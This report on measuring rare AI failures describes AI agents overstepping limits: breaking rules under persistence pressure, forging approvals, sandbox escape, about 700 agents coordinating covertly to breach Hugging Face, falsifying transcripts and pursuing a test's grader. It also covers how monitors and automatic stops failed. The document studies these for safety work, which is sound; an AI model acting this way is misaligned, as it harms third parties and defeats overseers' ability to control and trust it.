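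Two of their four methods used importance sampling, this time by making inputs likely to cause the event more common. The other two extrapolated from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, without searching for an input that caused the event. One of these, a simple baseline, fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other, *quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD), split each recorded activation into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. With 65,536 samples, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to contain a few one-in-a-billion events.

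QLD treats the two parts as independent, the same assumption that failed for Knight and Leveson's programs. Wu and Hilton chose the parts to be uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still take extreme values together. In their results, importance sampling was more accurate than QLD, and the bell-curve method was barely better than always guessing the same number.

They still thought extrapolation worth pursuing because importance sampling has to find an example of the failure. They gave the example of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. Anyone can still estimate the probability of that output by treating the outputs as random. A dangerous behaviour might be just as hard to trigger on purpose, and a method that needs an example would then estimate its probability as zero.

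### Scoring the estimates and climbing in steps

Zero is the most dangerous estimate for anyone trying to bound risk, and it also caused a problem when Wu and Hilton scored their methods. Their scoring formula gave a penalty of 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate, but an infinite penalty for an estimate of zero. They avoided infinite penalties by adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

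Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace the formula with a *proper scoring rule*, under which an estimator does best on average by reporting its honest belief. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, then

penalty = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how much larger the penalty is for underestimates than for overestimates. At α = 1.5 the two penalties are about the same, and at α = 2 the penalty for underestimates is much larger.

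They also introduce a new estimator based on *multilevel splitting*, which breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. It starts with 2,000 activations and scores each by how close the target token is to being the model's choice. It keeps the best 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves the copies around at random without letting any fall below the lowest score it kept. It repeats these steps until the target token is the model's choice, then multiplies together the shares kept in each round. An event with a probability of 10^-9 takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4^23 is about 7 × 10^-10. Hellman multiplied the probabilities of the steps towards a nuclear war in the same way, but he had one crisis to learn from, while this method can create thousands of cases in every round.

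The table gives the average penalties, where lower is better.

| Layers in the model | QLD, even penalties (α = 1.5) | Splitting, even penalties | QLD, underestimates cost more (α = 2) | Splitting, underestimates cost more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

Splitting was more accurate overall, but QLD did far better when underestimates were penalized more heavily than overestimates, because it usually overestimates. Overestimating is better when setting a ceiling on total risk, although QLD overestimated most for the rarest events. Both methods did better than importance sampling at α = 1.5, the reverse of Wu and Hilton's result. Parulekar and Liu had fixed a bug in the QLD program and left out the adjustment that had corrected estimates of zero.

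Splitting sometimes gives estimates that are far too low because it samples from a smooth distribution fitted to the activations rather than from real inputs. In a check on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low when the fitted distribution was a bell curve, compared with 8% for the thicker-tailed curve that Parulekar and Liu chose. Repeating the calculation doesn't reveal the problem, because runs for the same token agree closely even when they are all wrong.

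The true probabilities are uncertain too. An event with a probability of 10^-9 occurs about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured rate has a standard error of nearly 50%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least certain cases, splitting no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5. They call their method a diagnostic rather than a way to certify safety. Nobody has shown that it works on large models, natural questions or answers longer than one token.

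### From one query to events per day

To turn elicitation probabilities into a daily figure, add them up over the day's queries. Suppose a chatbot receives a billion queries a day, of which 10,000 ask for help with the same dangerous task. Most have a very low elicitation probability, but a few have an unlucky wording:

| Wording | Requests a day | Elicitation probability | Expected harmful answers a day |
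| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 9,990 | 1 in a million | 0.01 |
| Unlucky | 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| All | 10,000 | 1 in 91,000 on average | 0.11 |

The developer should expect one harmful answer every nine days, or about 40 a year. A test of 1,000 of these requests has a 37% chance of including no unlucky wording. If it includes none, the developer would expect one harmful answer every 100 days, underestimating the rate by a factor of 11. The median elicitation probability would be just as misleading, because the total depends on the average.

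Keeping the chance of any harmful answer in a year below 1% would require an average elicitation probability below about 3 in a billion. Wu and Hilton studied probabilities in this range, but they could check their estimates only because their models were small enough to run billions of times.

A harmful answer may not lead to a catastrophe, because its information may be wrong or already public, or the user may be unable or unwilling to act on it. None of these methods estimates the fraction of harmful answers that lead to a catastrophe.

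### A user who keeps trying

These forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues draw both sets from one source and leave the case where the queries change to later work. They suggest that developers test with past queries or run a small trial before release, but people use new models for new purposes, and attackers adapt to the model's answers.

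How much a change in the queries matters depends on how much more common it makes the dangerous ones. If no query is more than c times as common in use as in the test distribution, then

failure probability in use ≤ c × failure probability in the test distribution

If c is 1,000, a failure probability of 10^-9 in the test distribution guarantees a failure probability of at most 10^-6 in use. This is one reason to estimate probabilities much smaller than the expected number of queries seems to require. Wu and Hilton suggest testing with a distribution wide enough to give every possible query some chance of appearing. Such a distribution might even expose a model that behaves well only when it seems to be in a test.

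A determined user can make c very large. Wu and Hilton's small models had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so 20 tokens chosen uniformly at random have a probability of about 10^-94 of forming a particular sequence. A user who discovers that this sequence causes a failure can send it every time, which raises its probability to 1 and makes c about 10^94. No estimate of a failure probability is accurate enough to be useful after being multiplied by a number that large.

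Even without such a discovery, a user can get a harmful answer by repeating a request. If the elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, a user who sends the request 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A user who also changes the wording may reach a probability thousands of times higher, as the 25 rephrasings showed. If the user then publishes the wording, thousands of other people can copy it. A query with a 1% elicitation probability produces an expected 0.01 harmful answers if it is sent once, but 10 if it is sent 1,000 times. A forecast may therefore be right about the riskiest query's elicitation probability and still underestimate the number of harmful answers by a factor of 1,000.

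Jones and colleagues propose that developers keep measuring elicitation probabilities after release, so they can update the forecast as queries change and see how much longer the model can run at low risk. This would help with gradual changes but may be too slow for a wording that spreads in a day.

A separate program can limit repeated attempts without relying on the model. If it blocks an account after 100 dangerous requests, and no wording has an elicitation probability above one in a million, each account has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. The limit prevents further attempts only if the program recognises dangerous requests and people can't easily open new accounts. It doesn't establish the one in a million bound, which must also hold for wordings that nobody has tested.

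## How often AI agents break rules during long tasks

An agent can break a rule at any of the hundreds of steps in a run, whereas a chatbot answers each query once. The risk of a long run depends on how the chance of a violation changes during the run. If the chance is the same at every step, a run twice as long has twice the cumulative hazard. If it grows, short tests make long runs look safer than they are. Experiments in 2026 found that some models break certain rules more often as a conversation gets longer, and that telling agents to keep working can double the violation rate. Most of the theory comes from studies of whether agents finish their tasks, not whether they break rules.

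### A half-life for agents

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, rates them by the length of task they can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures. The agent's *50% horizon* is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate. In every minute of a task, measured in human time, it has the same chance of a mistake that ruins the attempt. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive sample:

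chance of success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/T), where T is the 50% horizon

In one model, doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success. The model would hold if tasks were chains of small subtasks, all of them necessary, and agents couldn't recover from failing one.

The constant-hazard model predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Claude Opus 4.5 fits much less well. On METR's original task suite, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. With a constant hazard, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, and it would fail about 6% of 27-minute tasks rather than 20%.

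The figures for one AI model are noisy, and METR's upper limit for its 50% horizon was over 20 hours. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas the statistical model predicts a factor of about three. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks, so newer agents don't provide a cleaner test.

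Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the data:

chance of success = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and his estimate for humans was 0.37. With k at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes but still too long.

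The shape of the curve matters most where failures must be rare. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a constant hazard implies 99% success on tasks of about four minutes. With k at 0.6, the agent would reach 99% only on tasks of about 15 seconds. METR's own curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and, as Ord notes, gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. The tests are too small to show which curve is right.

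### Easy tasks and hard tasks

A falling curve for a whole set of tasks does not show that the hazard falls within any one of them. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. The hazard is constant within every task, but the average looks different:

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success on all tasks | Constant hazard fitted at one hour |
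| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 50% | 92% | 71% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 84% | 55% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% | 6% |

The success rate across all tasks declines more slowly than a constant hazard predicts, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the problem is general. If an agent's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.5, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce METR's fitted curve exactly, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazards.

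Running each task more than once helps to tell these cases apart. In Zhao's model,

chance that two runs of length t both succeed = chance that one run of length 2^(1/k) × t succeeds

If the hazard is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same cumulative hazard as one attempt at a two-hour task. In the example above, the chance that both one-hour attempts succeed is 55%, the same as for one two-hour attempt. If the hazard rises within tasks, a single task with the same cumulative hazard as two one-hour attempts is shorter than two hours.

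Zhao applied this test to METR's public records. For all five of the most capable models in the original release, the matching length was less than double, which suggests a rising hazard. In a later release, the same was true of three of the five models that allowed the strictest comparison. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of ten models showed a clear rise. The method assumes repeated runs are independent and long tasks have the same mix of difficulties as short ones. Because METR never tests one task at two lengths, a rise could also just mean that long tasks are disproportionately hard for agents. These results are weak evidence that the hazard rises, but they remove the main reason to believe it falls.

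*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes more direct experiments, which gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew. Models were also more likely to make a mistake when the conversation contained their earlier mistakes, which would make the hazard rise after the first error. Larger models were no less prone to this, but letting models reason before answering reduced the effect.

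### Finishing a task and obeying the rules

None of these studies measures whether agents follow rules. An agent can fail a task without breaking any rule, or complete it by breaking one. Agents can also recover more easily from mistakes in their work than from broken rules. An agent can rewrite a faulty program before handing it in, but if it deletes records it was told to keep, finishing the task well doesn't bring them back.

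Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure compliance separately from task success. They calculate risk as the share of runs with a violation multiplied by the average severity of a violation. They leave this figure out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Their severity scale also can't distinguish an expensive mistake from a disaster, because it counts the worst violations only four times as much as the mildest.

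### Prohibitions that fade

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether models' compliance with rules changes over a conversation. In 4,416 trials, 12 models worked through a scripted investigation of a faulty web application, using simulated tools. On the second turn, each model read a document containing eight rules. Three required it to include something in every response, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the script asked for a detailed incident report, and a program checked the report against the rules.

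The sharpest change was in Mistral Large 3, one of four models for which Gamage recorded each rule separately. The table gives the share of its reports that complied with four of the rules, with 30 trials at each length:

| Turn at which the model wrote the report | Include the incident number | No first person | No code blocks | No bullet points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73% |
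| 10 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 53% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% | 73% | 37% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 77% | 33% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 27% |
| 25 | 100% | 97% | 53% | 20% |

A test that stopped at turn 5 would have found violations of the bullet-point rule in 27% of reports, a third of the rate at turn 25. A test that checked only for the incident number would have found no violations, however long it ran.

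The results only partly support Gamage's conclusion that models gradually stop following prohibitions but keep following requirements. Compliance with most prohibitions stayed high, and the ban on bullet points accounts for most of the decline. One Qwen model's compliance with that ban fell from 60% to 10%, while an Nvidia model's rose and fell without a clear trend. Google's Gemma 4 broke the ban twice in 363 trials and broke no other rule. Models also failed to meet some requirements. The Qwen model put the required tag at the end of its reports less than half the time, even at turn 5.

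One explanation is that the rules lose influence as more text follows them, which fits the finding that the amount of text predicted failures better than the number of turns. Another is that models imitate their own earlier responses. Previous answers that include an incident number remind the model to include it again, but answers without bullet points don't visibly remind it to avoid them. Once a bullet point appears, the model has an example to copy. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it didn't test important prohibitions, such as those against revealing passwords, which developers may also have reinforced in training. Gamage recommends repeating the rules every seven to ten turns for the models that declined fastest.

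An agent can also break a rule it can still see because it has lost track of the facts the rule applies to. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, had small models move files without touching any that were locked, while background events locked and unlocked files. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it did not reason before each command, and in 1.4% to 2.3% when it did. Doubling the length of the task raised the rate with reasoning to nearly 5%, but the rate was only 1.7% when the model could also see all its earlier reasoning.

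Old notes could make the model more likely to break the rule. In 75 cases, the model had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and an event then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, the model moved the locked file in 31 of these cases, but in 10 when the researchers removed the notes. With fresh reasoning and the notes still in view, it moved the file in 21. The model remembered the rule but applied it as if the file were still unlocked.

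### Agents that are told not to stop

Developers often instruct agents to keep going until a task is complete, because this improves their results on long tasks. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, measured what such persistence does when a task is impossible within the rules. They wrote three tasks of this kind:

- An agent had to shrink a set of stored records below a limit, which it could do only by deleting some that were under a legal hold.
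- An agent had to release new software, but the release manager had not issued the necessary approval.
- An agent had to send a partner a customer list that included people whose details the company was not allowed to share.

In each case the agent could stop and report the problem. In the persistent condition, it had instructions not to leave the task unfinished, and a program sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped. Across four models, the share of runs with violations rose from 29.2% without this pressure to 58.3% with it. The only commercial model broke no rules in 48 runs without the pressure. By the rule of three, its violation rate was below about 6% with 95% confidence, but only under those conditions. With the pressure, it broke the rules in 27.1% of runs.

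Lee and colleagues then added simulated users to the persistent condition, with these results for the three open models:

| Condition | Share of runs with a violation |
| --- | --- |
| No user, no added persistence | 38.9% |
| No user, persistence | 68.8% |
| Persistence, user who says "I trust you" | 65.3% |
| Persistence, average of three users who ask nothing | 53.7% |
| Persistence, user who asks the agent to justify each step | 41.7% |

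In runs with the questioning user, the violation rate was close to the rate without added persistence, a reversal of about nine-tenths of the rise. The questions may not account for all of that reduction, because every run with a simulated user also paused for sign-off before the agent's first change to a file or database, and the runs without users did not. Violations were 12 percentage points lower with the questioning user than with the three users who asked nothing. The questions gave no hint that anything was wrong, so an agent could apparently recognise the violation when it had to explain itself.

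The same team tested persistence on a much larger scale in *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). They created 97 workplace scenarios in seven fictional organisations and ran 12 open models through them, for 13,968 runs. As before, no agent could complete its task without breaking a rule. The researchers also varied whether the user stated the rule or the agent had to find it in an internal document.

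| Where the rule appeared | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

These averages cover very different models. With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke the documented rules in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%.

The agents had seldom overlooked the rules they broke. In 98.3% of the violations of documented rules with persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used one of the organisation's work tools. A language model acting as judge examined 98 of these violations and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Agents usually cited the user's goal as their reason. Repeating a rule might help a model that forgets it, but seems less likely to help one that has just written it down and decided that finishing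 the task matters more.

Persistence nearly doubled the typical length of a run, from 22 tool calls to 41, so some of the extra violations may come from having more opportunities rather than a higher chance of a violation at each one. But longer runs can't explain all of them, because half of the violations that occurred only with persistence came before the program had first sent the agent back to work, when persistence consisted only of the opening instruction to finish the task.

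### What a provoked violation rate measures

Testers also try to provoke the most capable commercial models. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in 1.5% of adversarial runs. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two OpenAI models in a simulated network and counted how often they attacked targets outside their assignment by tampering with software those targets relied on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber requests to Astra.

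The two OpenAI figures suggest that Astra was more inclined than Sol to attack in that setting. Neither can be compared with the figure for Opus 5.5, which comes from a different test and counts attempts at a different violation. And none of the three is the chance that an ordinary run ends in a violation. That chance depends on how often ordinary work puts an agent in a situation like the tested one:

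violation rate in use = s × v + (1 − s) × u

Here s is the share of runs that contain such a situation, v is the violation rate in those runs, and u is the rate in the other runs. Testers choose situations that make s close to 1, because they would otherwise need a very large number of runs to see any violations. Their results estimate v but provide almost no information about s or u.

Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a conflict like those in Unfinished-Bench, and a company uses a model that, like GLM 5.3, breaks the rule in 1% of them. If there are no violations in other runs, the overall rate is 1 in 100,000. At 10,000 runs a day, that is about 37 violations a year. To keep the total risk of catastrophe below 1% for the year, the chance that a given violation is catastrophic must be less than 1 in 3,650. No experiment described here measured that chance.

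A rate measured in tests designed to provoke violations is not a safe upper limit either. Real conversations can run far beyond Gamage's 25 turns, and real conflicts may provoke more violations than invented ones. The model may also detect the test and break fewer rules during it, and an attacker can keep trying. At a rate of 1.5% per run, 46 independent runs give about an even chance of at least one escape attempt.

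### Telling an agent and stopping it

All the rules in these experiments were compliance safeguards. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compared an agent left to follow a procedure on its own with an agent whose tool calls were checked by a program before they ran. The program stores rules in a formal language that can express order, such as "search before answering". It blocks any call that would break a rule, given everything the agent has done so far.

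The experiment tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure with simple arithmetic tools, under three conditions. In the baseline, the program only scored the run afterwards. In "block and warn", it blocked a bad call and explained why, but allowed the call if the agent repeated it exactly. In "soft block", it ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. Each model's score is the weighted share of rules it satisfied.

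| Model | Baseline | Block and warn | Soft block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Blocking with a warning improved five of the seven models. Agents could get past the block by repeating the call, but few did. The block was therefore a well-timed reminder rather than an enforced barrier, and it worked because most violations were mistakes about the order of steps. An agent that has decided to break a rule to finish its task might repeat the call.

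The score understates how well ending the run works, because it also counts required steps that the agent never reached. A checker can stop a forbidden call, but it can't make an agent carry out a required one. This is a serious limitation for a hospital procedure in which every check matters, but it matters less for preventing a catastrophe, where the aim is usually to keep something from ever happening. The prohibitions that became less effective in Gamage's trials are of this kind. A program could have rejected every report that contained a bullet point, and it would have been as easy to do at turn 25 as at turn 5.

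Elkoussy and Perez also used the scores to train a small model, which raised its compliance from 0.56 to 0.78. Such training can make violations rarer, but it is still a compliance safeguard.

Enforcement has its own drawbacks. Stopping an agent halfway through a transaction can leave accounts or records in an inconsistent state. Experts have to write the rules, and the program enforces only the ones they thought of. Enforcement also works only if the agent cannot change or bypass it. In the software-release task, the system blocked any release without an approval, but the agent had enough access to create the approval itself or switch the check off. In Unfinished-Bench, the most common way agents broke a rule was to use the tool's emergency option after the normal command was blocked, although the written conditions for using that option had not been met. The tool enforced the normal procedure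 but not those conditions.

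## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and failures shared by many copies

The experiments in the previous section treated each run as a separate trial. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once in a test of hacking skill, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all the attackers were copies of one model, and they exchanged messages. A group like this provides much less evidence about safety than you would expect from its size, and it can do harm that no member could do alone.

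### From a missing file to an attack

The problem began in training two months earlier. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes an agent that needed a file it could not reach. On 12 May it left a note on an internal server that supplied software to all the agents, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to write their own, which was a way of communicating that nobody at OpenAI had intended.

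Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the server. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how significant the message board was. Each warning had passed without a disaster, as with the Shuttle's eroded O-rings.

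By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others dropped their own projects to help. Less than 13 hours after agents first ran a command in those systems, they had administrator-level control of several groups of Hugging Face's computers. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the breach to its own agents until 20 July.

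The agents were trying to score well on the test, and many had tasks that were impossible to do as instructed. They soon worked out how to generate the answers, but they believed a grader would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI did not run that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers. Hundreds of copies had drawn the same wrong conclusion from a published paper about the test, and the error remained after tens of thousands of messages. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, whereas OpenAI describes a search for solutions.

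### What the copies had in common

About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had unintentionally rewarded it for exceeding its limits. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent took administrator control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward. OpenAI reviewed the records and found that such behaviour had become more common during one of the model's training runs. The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but serious cases rose sharply.

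Each reward changes the weights that every later copy starts from, so two agents that never exchange a message still share whatever training taught them by mistake. Erasing the message board in July did not undo that training. The agents that rebuilt the board came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed.

They also found the same tasks difficult. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Eckhardt and Lee described the same pattern in separately written programs, which fail together on hard inputs.

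Unlike the agents, those programs could not recruit each other. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out, but of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack, more than 90% took part.

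### Twelve hundred agents as a sample

If 1,200 agents decide independently and each has the same chance of joining an attack, the number who join should vary little from one batch to the next:

| Chance that one agent joins | Expected number of attackers | Range in 95% of batches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 | 0 to 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 12 | 6 to 19 |
| 1 in 5 | 240 | 213 to 267 |
| 7 in 12 | 700 | 667 to 733 |

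Only the last row allows for 700 attackers, and its probability comes from the result itself. That row also doesn't explain the timing. METR found that after one agent confirmed a way in, participation rose within hours from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%. If each of the 533 agents had kept an independent 20% chance of joining, about 107 would have joined, give or take 18, but more than 480 did.

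The violation rate also depends on which agents one counts. OpenAI withheld the exact number it launched, but if it was 30,000, about 2% attacked Hugging Face. Among the agents that used the board, the share was 58%. None of these percentages is a fixed property of the model, so a developer can't multiply one by next year's number of runs to predict how many violations will occur.

Statisticians measure the loss of evidence with the correlation between two agents' outcomes, ρ. It is 0 if the outcomes are independent and 1 if they always match. If every pair in a group of n has the same correlation, the group estimates the average violation rate only as precisely as a smaller number of independent agents would:

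effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation, ρ | Effective trials from 1,200 agents | Effective trials from 1 million agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,200 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 546 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 92 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The effective number of agents never exceeds 1/ρ, however many take part. Nobody knows ρ for OpenAI's agents, and one incident is not enough to estimate it. A developer would need to observe many groups of agents that differ in what their members share. For example, some groups could contain models trained separately, and others could contain copies that cannot communicate.

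A clean record loses value too. If 1,200 independent agents all behave well, the rule of three puts the violation rate below 0.25%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the whole batch acts as one agent, so that either all of them break the rule or none does. The chance of a clean batch is then

0.1 × (1 − p) + 0.9 × (1 − p)^1,200

At p = 50%, the first term is 5% and the second is practically zero, so the 95% upper bound on p rises from 0.25% to 50%. Running a million agents in the batch would not lower it.

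Correlation also affects how much damage a given violation rate can do. Suppose an attack needs 100 agents at once, and each agent in a batch of 1,200 has a 1% chance of joining. If the agents decide independently, about 12 will join, and the chance of reaching 100 is negligible. If all of them join in 1% of batches and none join in the rest, the average is still 12, but the attack succeeds in that 1% of batches.

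The chance of a violation can itself change with the size of the group. METR judged that the agents on the board reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. An agent tested on its own has no other agents to recruit it and no stolen passwords to pick up. The violation rate measured in such a test may be accurate for lone agents but far too low for thousands of agents that can find each other.

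The investigation was also exposed to shared weaknesses. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that the analysing copies often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying, and it could not rule out that they had misled the investigators. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications that METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but more skilful ones would have been harder to detect.

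### Counts from other tests

Other companies' agents have exceeded their instructions, as OpenAI's did. METR notes that they too have set up improvised message boards. In its own cyber tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. If the runs were independent, this result is compatible with a true rate of affected runs anywhere from 4% to 15%. The actions were probably not independent, because 19 actions scattered at random would have affected 17 or 18 runs. Either one unsanctioned action makes another more likely, or the conditions in some runs make such actions more likely than in others.

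Axios reported on 26 September 2026 that tens of thousands of incidents were under investigation at OpenAI. That count is alarming, but we can't estimate the risk from it without knowing the number of runs and the severity of each incident. Thirty thousand incidents would be 1% of three million runs, but only 0.001% of three billion. If many of the incidents came from one flaw in training, we would also learn less from them than from the same number of unrelated incidents.

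OpenAI points out that customers' agents have protections that the July agents lacked. In preliminary experiments after the breach, its standard instructions and the software around its coding agent cut the tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. That is a large reduction for what is mostly a compliance safeguard, but how many attacks remain depends on the starting rate. If 10% of runs would otherwise include such an attack, a hundredfold cut leaves 1 in 1,000 runs, or ten a day at 10,000 runs a day.

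### A stop that failed when needed

After the breach, OpenAI tightened its network security and extended its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a new rule that required staff to pause the activity after a serious alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

On 20 September a model in training got past the restrictions again and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Staff stopped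 it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alarm.

The detector worked but the stop did not, so this was a barrier failing on demand, like a fire door that stays open when the alarm rings. One failure in one known demand is a small sample, but it is still evidence against a very low failure rate. If the stop failed on fewer than 1 demand in 20, the chance of a failure on the first demand would have been less than 5%. Earlier stops may have worked without anyone reporting them, which would make this evidence weaker.

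The human backup was not independent either. OpenAI said that when the run failed to stop automatically, staff became confused about whether it should have been stopped. The automatic failure therefore made the human failure more likely. If the dependence is "high" on the scale used in THERP, the nuclear industry's method for estimating human error, the human backup can at most halve the risk.

Training had not removed the behaviour. OpenAI said that it would not resume training this model, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". It paused training and tool use for all its most capable models while it closed the gap and retested the system.

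OpenAI has since built Control Room, a central system for stopping models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that the software running a model needs clearance from Control Room before returning an answer, and that the monitoring system can trigger a stop itself. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks every request. A failure like September's, in which the stop does not happen, should therefore be much less likely.

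This is an enforced barrier, and OpenAI can test it without knowing a model's goals. Three hundred successful drills in a row would put its failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the strictest industrial limit for equipment that acts on demand, would take 30,000 successful drills in a row, or about 12 days at 35 seconds each. But the drills would have to resemble real emergencies. In July agents gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, and an agent that controlled the stopping system could make the system grant permission when it should refuse.

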